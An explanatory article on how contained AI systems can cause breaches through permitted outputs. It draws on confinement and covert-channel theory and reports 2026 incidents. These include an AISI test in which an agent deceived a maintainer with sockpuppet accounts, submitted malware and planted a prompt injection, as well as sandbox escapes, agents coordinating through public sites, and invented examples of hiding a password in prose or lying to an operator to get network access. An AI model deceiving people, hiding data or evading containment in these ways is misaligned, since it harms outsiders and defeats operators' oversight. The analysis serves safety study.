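# How a contained AI can breach containment through the outputs it is allowed to produce

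## What is a containment breach if nothing has been broken?

AI containment means keeping an AI system from affecting anything outside a boundary set by its operators, the people who run the system, supervise it or approve its actions. A laboratory may want to test a model whose behaviour it cannot yet predict, or a company may want an AI to write and run code without putting its other computers at risk. Both would usually use a sandbox, which is a restricted computing environment such as a container, a virtual machine or an isolated network.

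A sandbox limits what a program can see and reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that a sandbox on Linux can give a program its own network, view of the file system and list of running processes, so that the program touches only what somebody has explicitly allowed. AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by running software, often work in sandboxes. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes coding agents that run each task in a cloud sandbox with network restrictions, quotas on computing resources and its own copy of the files.

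The most obvious way a sandbox can fail is through a technical escape, in which the program defeats the isolation mechanism, for example by exploiting a software flaw. But even a sandbox without flaws has an opening that its operators put there. A chatbot has to display text, and a coding agent has to hand back code. *Sandlock* (2026), a design for confining agents on developers' own machines, starts from the fact that agents legitimately need access to package registries (public stores of ready-made software), documentation servers and the services that host language models. Whether the isolation mechanism holds is a separate question from what the contained system can do through that opening.

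Engineers can closely monitor a contained AI's permitted outputs. In the *Kairos* (2026) design, an agent can affect the outside world only through a small, fixed set of channels, such as those for files and network traffic. A monitor on those channels catches each effect whether it came from a script or from a tool call, which is a structured request that software carries out for the agent, such as sending an email or running a command. Deciding what to stop is harder. Access rules typically limit an agent to a fixed list of resources, and *LACUNA* (2026) points out that such rules cannot constrain the flow of information inside a permitted operation. For example, a rule can allow email to a supplier without settling what the email ought to contain.

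### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists described this difficulty half a century before there were AI agents to contain. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who wants to run somebody else's program, the "service", on confidential data, as when a firm runs a rented tax program on its payroll. Lampson assumed that people already knew how to stop the service from reading files the customer had not given it. But the service must see the data it works on, and its owner may have written it to send that data back to him. Preventing this is the confinement problem. Lampson observed that a customer whose service does its job badly at least has wrong answers to complain about, whereas a leak generally leaves no sign.

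He listed the ways he could think of for the service to leak data. It might write the data to a file in its owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears. It might send a message to another of the owner's programs. It might open and close a file in a pattern that a second program can detect, because the system doesn't let two programs use the file at once. It might also vary how heavily it uses the machine, or encode the data in the bill.

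The bill is the most broadly applicable example. The service's owner needs a copy to charge the customer, so no one can simply close the channel. Suppose an honest charge would be about 40 dollars and the customer cannot check it to the cent. The service charges 40.17. The last two digits can take any of a hundred values, and a table the owner drew up in advance turns 17 into, say, the salary band of the firm's chief executive. The bill looks plausible, so the customer pays it. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question) and that cutting it to zero would take much more.

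*A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that leaking even a few bits may not be tolerable when both ends of the channel are capable AI agents. If the sender and receiver can each work out which fact about the customer would be most damaging to leak, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis, they can agree on the topic without sending any bits, and a single bit conveys the answer.

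Lampson sorted his examples into three classes of channel. Storage channels are anything the operating system keeps that the service can write and an unconfined program can read, including the files, messages and file locks in his examples. Legitimate channels are those the service uses in its proper business, such as the bill. Covert channels are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load that a program puts on a shared machine. *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, gives a simple version of a load channel. The sending program gives up the processor at once to send a 0 and uses its full turn to send a 1. The receiver reads the message by timing how long it waits for the processor.

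Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would close every channel. Lampson called this total isolation and judged it "quite impractical". Such a program cannot ask the operating system for anything, and merely by running it causes input, output and memory traffic that others can observe. A second objection for AI is that total isolation would make the system useless. *Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) applied the confinement problem to AI in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had judged a truly leakproof system "impossible, or at least pointless" (quoted in *On Controllability of AI*, 2020). *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that a machine completely imprisoned in a virtual world could not help with any real problem, because all information about the real world would be kept from it.

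So Lampson looked for something weaker than isolation. He first let a confined program call other programs, provided they were either trusted or also confined. For legitimate and covert channels he then proposed masking, in which the caller, not the confined program, determines everything that goes into them. Under masking, the customer writes the bill. Lampson noted that industrial purchasing works this way. The vendor publishes a price specification, and the customer computes the charge from it and sends a purchase order, which the vendor may refuse but not alter. For covert channels, the operating system has to force the program's behaviour to match the caller's specification, if necessary by slowing it down or generating spurious disk traffic. Where this would hurt performance too much, the customer can accept some leakage and cap the channel's capacity.

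Masking requires the customer to know what the right message would be. This is possible with a bill but usually not with an AI system, because an operator who could specify the answer word for word would not need the system. Schroeder de Witt analyzes an intermediate case, in which the customer cannot compute the bill and can check only that it looks roughly plausible. This customer cannot mask the channel without giving up the service, and is left with only an upper limit on how much can leak. Anyone who reads an AI's report on a subject they have not mastered is in the same position.

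Lampson's problem is also narrower than AI containment because it covers only the harm done when the customer's data reaches the service's owner, not harm from reading the service's output. He mentioned that a service might injure the customer by failing to "perform as advertised", but set this aside because he saw no general technical solution short of certifying the program. A contained AI whose report misleads its reader does the kind of harm he set aside.

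Later writers on computer security rearranged Lampson's classes. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen reported that the field had come to call both storage and timing channels covert, and had moved the misuse of legitimate channels under a separate heading, information hiding. In his account, covert channels connect two programs that are not allowed to communicate at all. In information hiding, the two parties may communicate but a censor restricts the subject, so they hide forbidden content in approved content. His standard example is a picture that holds a message in the lowest two bits of each pixel, where nobody would notice the change. Hiding a message inside other content so that an observer does not notice it is called steganography. Usage still varies. Schroeder de Witt calls the leak through the bill covert, while Lampson used it as his model of a legitimate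 channel. For AI, the narrow sense of "covert" is more useful because it distinguishes an unintended path, such as processor load, from one the operators provided.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), the official American guidance of the period, left out much of what now matters. It conceded that where users control access to their own files, an operating system cannot determine whether a program acting for a user may legitimately release that user's information. A malicious program could give the data away through proper requests, so looking for covert channels in such a system had little point. The guide also excluded channels that only administrators or operators could exploit, because they "must be trusted anyway" and had easier ways to leak secrets. That exclusion was sensible when the adversary was a hidden piece of code, but it is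 less so when the confined program can hold a conversation with the administrator.

### Breach through permitted output

A permitted output channel is any path that the operators provide for the system to send out text, files, code, messages or tool calls. A breach through permitted output happens when the system's output through one of these channels affects something outside the boundary in a way the operators meant to prevent, while the isolation mechanism stays intact.

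Each part of the definition excludes something. The effect has to lie outside the boundary, so a rude answer on the operator's screen is not a breach if it has no effect beyond that screen. The operators must have meant to prevent the effect, so a message that is a breach in one setting may be acceptable in another. Similarly, Gligor observed of covert channels that a data flow forbidden by one security policy may be an authorised channel under another. The path must also be permitted. An intact mechanism is not enough, because covert channels leave it intact too. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels* describes them as typically a side effect of trusted software functioning properly.

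Permitted output can cause a breach through people, hidden data, or tool calls and code. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) lists similar dangers: information leakage, social engineering (getting past a barrier by manipulating the people who control it) and cyberattacks from within the container. The last of these is largely technical escape. Tool calls replace it here because operators now give agents the means to act on outside systems, which agents can use to do damage without attacking their containers. Three invented cases show how the definition applies.

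A laboratory keeps a model on a machine with no network connection and reads its answers on a single screen. The model is helping to trace a fault in a city's water pumps. Late one night it reports that it has found the fault, that it needs live readings to confirm it, and that waiting until morning risks a burst main. The operator on duty, who is authorised to connect the machine, plugs in the network cable, but the reported fault does not exist. The model used only the screen, which was a permitted channel, and the isolation held until the operator ended it. This is still a breach, even though an authorised person made the connection, because the laboratory set the boundary to keep this model offline and the operator removed it on the basis of a false account. If the fault had been real and the laboratory's rules had allowed emergency connections, there would have been no breach, because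 the boundary's owners would have chosen to move it. The definition therefore works only if someone has decided in advance what the boundary is for.

At another firm, a model summarises the week's server logs, which contain an administrator's password, and the firm posts the summary on a public page. The first letters of the opening sentences spell the password. The model has hidden it in prose, much as the program in Lampson's example hides data in the cents of a bill. The summary is otherwise accurate and well written, and a filter that searches it for the password finds nothing, because the string never appears there. A reader who knows the scheme can recover the password from the page.

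An agent might manage a company's storage and be allowed one tool, which deletes any folder the agent names. Its job is to clear out old backups, but it sends a correctly formed request naming the folder of live customer records, and the software deletes them. The tool was on the approved list and the credentials were valid. Similarly, if the permitted output is a program and an employee installs it on a machine outside the sandbox, it does harm when it runs there on someone else's authority.

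A kernel exploit does not meet the definition. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and containers on one machine share it. If a contained program sends the kernel a malformed request, uses a flaw to take over the host machine and opens a network connection, the result may be the same as what happened to the laboratory with the water pumps. But this is a technical escape, because the isolation mechanism has failed. The remedies also differ, since a software patch would fix the kernel flaw but would not have changed the night operator's mind.

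Some breaches involve both a permitted output and a software flaw. An agent might return its charts as image files, one of them malformed so that the viewing program on the operator's workstation runs code hidden inside it. This technically meets the definition, because the file left through a permitted channel and the sandbox held, but the breach also depended on a software flaw outside the sandbox. The case is most accurately counted as a breach through permitted output with respect to the sandbox and as a technical exploit with respect to the workstation, since each needs its own defence. Babcock and colleagues addressed both when they proposed adding noise to outputs, to destroy hidden messages, and "controlling the ways output is viewed".

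Misconfiguration is neither escape by exploit nor a breach through permitted output. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has disclosed cybersecurity tests in which the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the model connected to the open internet. The model didn't need to defeat a barrier to use that connection, but it wasn't a permitted channel either, because nobody had meant it to exist. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) separates such exposure from escape by exploit. It should also be kept separate from permitted output, because checking the configuration would have been enough to prevent it.

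### Whether the system has to intend it

The definition refers to the operators' intentions but not the system's, so a breach can be accidental. The agent that deleted the customer records may have misread a folder name. A model can leak a password by copying a log too faithfully into a report. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), an early paper on containing systems of human-level ability, mentioned security risks "arising from accidents and defects". Single-minded pursuit of an assigned task falls between accident and malice, and Raftari considers it sufficient for severe harm without any broad hostile objective. *Incident Report* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an agent that deceived people although nobody had instructed it to.

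Leaving intent out of the definition is also practical, because operators can establish what left the sandbox and what effect it had far more easily than what the model believed or wanted at the time. An inquiry that had to settle intent first might never conclude that a breach had occurred.

Intent affects how bad a breach is likely to be. Schroeder de Witt argues that a program without a strategy has no particular reason to use the few bits it leaks on the most damaging fact in the file. A capable agent that is trying to pass something on can choose that fact, so limiting how much information leaks no longer limits the harm.

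## Have AI agents already done this?

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test by the British institute AISI. They used an internet connection that AISI had deliberately provided, and AISI reported that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox. This is the clearest public case of a breach through permitted output, although AISI's own choices contributed to it. Most of the year's other incidents are harder to classify because they also involved a software flaw, a set-up mistake or an unapproved channel.

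### The AISI incident of 25–28 July

AISI tests AI models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that an agent has to break into, for example to find protected data. In this exercise it compared an existing range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. Each agent worked inside a virtual machine that separated it from AISI's other systems, but had open internet access so that it could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the most the models could do.

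In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not sanctioned. AISI counted 19 in total. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. These proportions are only a rough guide, because AISI traced the actions mainly to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

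That effort lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*, a summary of AISI's technical report. The agent searched the public internet for words connected with the fictional range. By coincidence, they led it to a real public software project on GitHub whose developers had no connection to the test. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a developer's email address also happened to use a domain the agent had already seen in its sandbox's network records. The agent concluded that a machine inside the range would install the project's next release, so malicious code in that release would let the agent in. An attack that reaches its target through software the target trusts is called a supply-chain attack.

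The agent couldn't change the project's code without approval from a maintainer, a person who decides which changes the project accepts. So the agent researched the project's maintainers, opened GitHub accounts under invented names, and submitted a pull request, a proposed change to the code. The pull request fixed a real bug but also contained malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and publicly warned the maintainer. The agent's account denied it and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. A second account then posed as an unconnected user who had reviewed the code and found it safe. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent planned to delay this comment so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The first account then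 thanked the second for its verification. The false accounts that human attackers once used to press the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, also posed as unconnected users.

Demir told Reuters that he had not realised he was arguing with an AI agent and that its replies made him doubt his own conclusion. He settled the matter by running the code in his own sandbox and assessing it with Claude's help. Once the malware was public, the agent edited its earlier posts and described the malicious code as left over from private testing.

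The agent also approached people directly, sending five file transfers under invented names. Two carried malicious files, and the others contained arguments for accepting and releasing the change. AISI could not establish whether anybody opened them. The agent also targeted AI coding assistants. In a bug report on a second project by the same developer, it planted instructions for these assistants to download and run a malicious program. This is a prompt injection, a set of instructions placed in material that an AI reads in the hope that the AI will follow them as if they came from its user.

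Agents in separate runs were not supposed to work together, and their virtual machines gave them no way to do so. But one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these messages. Gooding also describes a shared repository that served as a message board, and a login credential that one agent left in public and others used to take over its account. When GitHub suspended the account, a Mythos 5 agent appealed while posing as a human. The runs stayed separate on AISI's machines, but agents could communicate through a public website using the same access they had for downloading tools.

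### What stopped it

The maintainer closed the pull request after concluding that it contained malware. AISI learned of the activity separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages.

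The alert came from general monitoring, three days after the first unsanctioned action. AISI had no system for watching the agents in real time or blocking their messages. It acknowledged that several attempts had nearly succeeded and had failed because a person was vigilant, with no technical barrier that would reliably have prevented them.

The sandboxes that limited the damage were the ones where recipients ran the agents' code, not the agents' own. While Demir was testing the malicious code, the agent briefly had control inside his isolated environment, but it did not get out or obtain any credentials. In another run, an agent's code executed in at least 53 containers that GitHub operates for automated updates. AISI found no sign that the code had escaped those containers, and no evidence of real-world harm overall.

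AISI's statement that no agent tried to break out covers only the barrier between the test machines and the institute's own systems. Agents did get round some of GitHub's restrictions, and SC Media reports that they opened hidden connections that made tools running inside the test environment reachable from the public internet. These connections used access that AISI had granted, so the isolation mechanism was intact, but they are a less clear example of permitted output than the messages to the maintainer.

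### How much AISI's own choices explain

Out-Law News says that AISI's technical report lists five possible contributing factors, including the disabled safeguards. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no classifiers attacked real targets. AISI accepts that its design choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and says that the public cannot get these models in the configuration it tested.

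The agents' instructions also did not forbid using the internet in this way or manipulating people. AISI explained that such rules had not seemed necessary for models that their developers had trained to behave well. Schneier (2026) read the exact prompt, which AISI published, and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. According to a reader's comment under his post, the prompt also encouraged agents to try other methods if their first one failed.

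If Schneier is right, whether there was a boundary to breach depends on what the operators meant to prevent. AISI gave the agents internet access to download tools and plainly did not want them to attack strangers. But it had not anticipated that they might, so it had never written down that limit or built anything to enforce it. An employee given a company phone would not need a rule against using it for fraud, but the AISI case suggests that operators can't yet count on agents to understand such unstated limits.

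In some runs, AISI mistakenly gave agents on the harder range the instructions for the easier one. Those instructions prohibited the intended way in, so an agent that took them literally had no legitimate way to complete the task. Gooding reports that this error affected the two most serious Mythos 5 runs. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but the error is only part of the explanation, because some agents behaved the same way with correct instructions.

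### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

In August, AISI said the evidence was mixed on whether the agent believed it was acting in the real world. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated GitHub as the real site and sometimes treated everything as part of the exercise. It also called the people it was targeting "personas". If it really believed they were characters in a test, the incident might be weak evidence of what it would do to people it recognised as real.

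*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), AISI's follow-up from November, tested this explanation by rerunning the incident in simulation. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its full history with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, removed the misleading word "persona" and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. The researchers let the model continue from each version while another program made up the replies to its tool calls, so that nothing reached the outside world. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

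With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it went on to attack the maintainer or prepare to in all 25 reruns. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, and the model still attacked or prepared to in 3 of 25 reruns.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave reasons that were not evidence either way. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep. Another was that the project's theme resembled that of the exercise, although the agent had found the project by searching for exactly that theme. All the invalid reasons the researchers observed favoured the conclusion that let the agent go on, which was that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers call this motivated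 reasoning. They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to training details and describe their evidence as indirect.

Mythos 5 could give the right answer about its situation and still act against it, so an innocent misunderstanding does not fully explain its behavior. This is a problem for anyone who supervises an agent by asking it whether its plan is safe. It also makes monitoring software that reads the agent's reasoning less reliable, because a false justification can mislead the monitor too. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents for that reason.

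Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 other simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a fluke. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party in 60% of runs. The figure was 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four. The differences are hard to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, which they were, so it might behave differently on the real internet. Anthropic's newer models attacked rarely or never, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested. When Mythos 5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, such as failing to open an account, and seldom the harm it would do. A more capable model with the same tendency would meet fewer obstacles.

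All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity challenges, and much of it relies on the models' own accounts of their reasoning. Anthropic has published a separate analysis of the incident, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, for review.

### Other incidents of 2026

An AI agent at Meta caused a security incident with a single forum post. According to Futurism's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The answer was wrong. An employee acted on it, and for almost two hours engineers could see large amounts of company and user data that they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

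A Meta spokesperson quoted in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data* said that no user data had been mishandled and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". She pointed out that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have checked it. That may be a fair defence of the agent, but it also describes how permitted output can cause a breach through a person. The agent needed no access to the data, because somebody who could open it followed the agent's advice. An ordinary mistake was enough to expose the data, and nothing in the published accounts suggests deception.

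In another case, a model did defeat its isolation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to adjust the learning rate during training. It had been told to post results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then making the pull request. Earlier models had given up at that point.

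OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record entries cite it, and together they cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890. One of those entries came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The content happened to be harmless. The model got out through a technical escape, but its effect spread through people and another AI reading ordinary text, which repairing the sandbox could not undo. If the model had posted its idea to Slack as instructed and an employee had mentioned it to a contestant, the records might have fallen in the same way with the sandbox intact.

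The attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, was far more serious, and it began with a permitted channel. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) reconstructs it from the accounts of the companies and outside investigators. OpenAI's sandboxes let agents install software from an internal package repository. On 12 May, an agent in training left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Agents then used the repository as a message board, and from 26 May they exploited a flaw to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed problems in late May, but the company did not respond adequately. It erased the board in early July while rebuilding the service after an outage. By 8 July, agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark had the board running again.

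Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They found publicly exposed Hugging Face credentials and used other flaws to take control of production servers. Hugging Face's security software connected the first signals but did not alert the on-call staff. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July.

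The intrusion itself was a technical escape, but the message board at first required no exploit. Agents left notes in a place where they were allowed to store and fetch files. This let agents from separate runs pool their work, and OpenAI attributes the scale of the attack to that pooling. A company that looked only for damage to the sandbox would have missed the first two weeks of this activity.

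Anthropic's incidents, three of which it disclosed on 30 July, happened in the misconfigured tests mentioned earlier, where Claude models could reach the open internet. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public store for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one of them leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. PyPI later removed the package. The model did not have to persuade anyone, because automated scanners routinely install new packages. This would have been a breach through permitted output if Anthropic had meant to provide the internet connection, as AISI did.

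Two other Claude models recognised a real company during these tests. One took its ability to reach the company's systems as permission to attack them. The other, an internal research model, stopped. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* covers a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic had missed because it relied on an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts. In that test, Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, which made the task impossible. Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards believing they were in a simulation, which is close to what AISI later found.

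ITPro also relays a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had left messages for one another on ten public websites, in addition to a German wiki that investigators had already identified. The sites included a high-school teacher's chemistry pages. The agents edited pages and wrote comments, against their task instructions, but did not hack the sites. Web access meant for reading is also an output channel if the agent can reach a site that anyone can edit, though operators often treat it as an input only.

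Some of the year's cases arose outside hacking exercises. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe agents on ordinary data-retrieval tasks that unsuccessfully probed public data services for weaknesses when normal downloads failed. They also cite an OpenAI model that could not find some county earnings figures, so it supplied nine values and claimed to have copied them from a chart on a website. The only agent in their sample in everyday use published a blog post attacking a volunteer maintainer who had closed its pull request. Its anonymous operator later came forward, so it is unclear how much of this the agent did on its own.

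Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that OpenAI disclosed the newest case, a near miss, on 18 November. After a reset of its context, the working record of its task, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects but is not certain that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist prompt injection.

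The table classifies these cases by the channel the agents used and the state of the isolation mechanism.

| Case | Channel used | Isolation broken? | Channel permitted? | What stopped it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI tests, July | GitHub posts and code, email, file transfers | No | Yes, but AISI had not foreseen this use | A student's warning and a maintainer's refusal; AISI then ended the runs | AISI |
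| Meta forum answer | Text on an internal forum | No sign of it | Partly: the engineer asked for an analysis but did not approve the post | Unauthorised access ended after almost two hours | Futurism |
| OpenAI, NanoGPT | Public pull request | Yes | No, only Slack | OpenAI closed the request after others had read it | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face attack | Package repository, then the open internet | Yes | Repository: yes, for installing software. Internet: no | No safeguard stopped the intrusion in time; OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July | Lemieux and Abouzeid |
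| Anthropic's tests | Internet connection left open by mistake | No, the set-up was faulty | No | PyPI removed the package after 15 installations; in another test the model stopped | Lemieux and Abouzeid |
| OpenAI agents on public websites | Comments and page edits | No sign of it | Reading yes, writing no | Not reported | ITPro |
| OpenAI email scripts | Outgoing email | No sign of it | Not to that recipient | The agent never ran the scripts | Hindustan Times |

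Only the AISI case combines an intact sandbox, a channel the operators had knowingly opened, and deliberate deception of outsiders. The Meta case comes closest but lacks the deception.

These cases can't show how often such breaches happen, because companies choose which incidents to disclose and may not notice others. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the security company Manifold had counted 59 public incidents of agents doing unintended harm between July 2025 and September 2026. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days, compared with ten days for AISI, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the root cause. In Lemieux and Abouzeid's own sample, only AISI had reported its total number of runs, including those where nothing went wrong.

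## What does a sandbox's security record tell us about these breaches?

The security record of containers and virtual machines gives an operator little reassurance about breaches through permitted output, even though it is longer and better documented than that of AI agents. It consists mainly of published vulnerabilities, contests in which researchers try to break out, and reports of real incidents. Vulnerability lists and contests count failures of a security mechanism, but in a breach through permitted output the mechanism works as intended. Incident reports cover more, though their writers have no reason to blame the sandbox for such a breach.

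### What each source counts

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the standard catalogue of published vulnerabilities. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow someone to violate a security policy. They advise against creating an entry when an authorised user makes a well-understood change to a product's configuration. The night operator who plugged in the network cable at the laboratory with the water pumps made roughly that kind of change, so nobody would file an entry against the virtual machine software because of it.

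The rules do leave room for new kinds of flaw. The organisations that create entries must not base their decision only on the type of technology, such as AI, and should create an entry if they can't reach a clear decision. An AI assistant that sends out files in a way its users could not have expected might therefore get an entry, but that entry would describe the assistant and so would not appear in the sandbox's record.

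The catalogue is incomplete even for technical escapes. Its rules advise against entries for products that were never publicly available, which would leave out a laboratory's in-house sandbox. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing, the American cybersecurity agency CISA told federal agencies in August that CVE is not a comprehensive list of vulnerabilities.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) concluded from a search of the CVE catalogue that operating-system sandboxes were "not yet airtight". It also included a diagram of possible attacks on a containment system. In two of them, the AI gained control through its outputs and no longer needed an exploit to get out of the virtual machine. The paper described these attacks as more critical to defend against because they bypass several layers of protection at once. However, a search of the catalogue could not have shown how likely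 they were.

Escape contests have even narrower rules. At Pwn2Own, the Zero Day Initiative pays researchers for attacks that use previously unknown flaws. To win a virtualisation prize at the Berlin contest in May 2026, a contestant had to start inside a virtual machine and run code of their choice on the host computer or in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Each attempt could last up to ten minutes and could not depend on anyone else clicking or typing, so an attack that worked by persuading the host's administrator could not have won.

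The contest also had a category for coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Its rules excluded "exploitation of intended functionality" and model outputs that cross no security boundary. The nearest thing to a prize for misusing permitted output was a $50,000 bonus for making Microsoft's Copilot assistant take unauthorised actions, such as sending emails in the victim's name. But contestants could claim it only if they had first exploited a flaw in a Microsoft 365 application to run their own code.

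The contests do show that a sandbox's clean record can end quickly, even for the kind of attack the record covers. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (2026), nobody had exploited VMware ESXi, a widely used hypervisor, at the contest before 2025. CyberInsider's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 concludes with $1.29 million paid for 47 zero-days* (2026) lists ESXi among the products that contestants exploited at the 2026 contest.

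AI models have begun to add to the record of sandbox escapes. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) gave models a command line inside a container and told them to get out. The researchers put a known flaw in each of the 18 tasks, and a model succeeded if it read a particular file on the host. The host was itself a virtual machine, so a model that succeeded was still confined.

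GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 40% of attempts at medium difficulty and in none at the two hardest levels. Within two months of publication, the researchers updated the paper because Claude Mythos Preview, with a larger computing budget, scored too high for the benchmark to measure its ability. A sandbox that held earlier models may therefore not hold newer ones, though this result does not show that Mythos Preview could escape from a container that has no flaws.

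Marchand and colleagues excluded the persuasion of operators from their tests. The models had an internet connection during the tests, but anything they sent over it could not affect their scores. This was a sensible choice for measuring escapes, but it means that a model could have scored zero while producing any amount of harmful output.

Incident reports start from the harm, so they can include breaches through permitted output, but they don't list these breaches as sandbox failures. For example, AISI described its own July incident as "not a case of a model escaping".

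None of these sources gives a rate of escape per deployment. The CVE list counts flaws, regardless of how many people exploit them, and Pwn2Own counts successes by experts who spent months or years preparing to attack a particular product. Incident collections rarely include deployments where nothing happened.

### What an isolation guarantee promises

A more reliable sandbox would not close this gap, because the gap is in what isolation is meant to guarantee. Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined that guarantee precisely in *Security Policies and Security Models* and called it noninterference. They modelled a system as a machine that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees.

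The test works by deletion. Take any sequence of commands, *w*, and let *w′* be the same sequence without the commands of a group *G*. Then *G* does not interfere with a user *u* if, for every possible *w*:

*what u sees after w = what u sees after w′*

A "user" can be a program, so *G* could be a contained AI and *u* anyone outside. Goguen and Meseguer called a group isolated if it does not interfere with other users and they do not interfere with it. Like Lampson's total isolation, this would rule out a useful AI, because deleting its answers could not change what any reader sees.

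For users who need to communicate, they defined a weaker policy called channel control. The policy names a set of permitted commands, *A*, and *w′* now leaves out only the group's other commands. Suppose an AI can write to a private scratch file and display text on an operator's screen, and *A* contains only the display command. Channel control guarantees that nothing the AI writes to the scratch file affects the operator's screen. But the display commands stay in both sequences, so the guarantee holds whether the AI displays a correct diagnosis or a false plea to connect the network cable.

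Ordinary containers don't offer this much, because they leave covert channels open. But even a perfect implementation would leave the content of authorised messages unrestricted. Goguen and Meseguer also excluded unauthorised facts that a reader infers from authorised information, and anything that users learn outside the system. In their view, a system's users must work out what they need from it before anyone can prove it is secure.

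SRI, the institute where the two worked, credits noninterference with providing a formal basis for military security policies. These policies keep highly secret information from users with lower clearance, so they can forbid that flow altogether. An AI's operator has to let messages through and stop only the harmful ones, which is harder.

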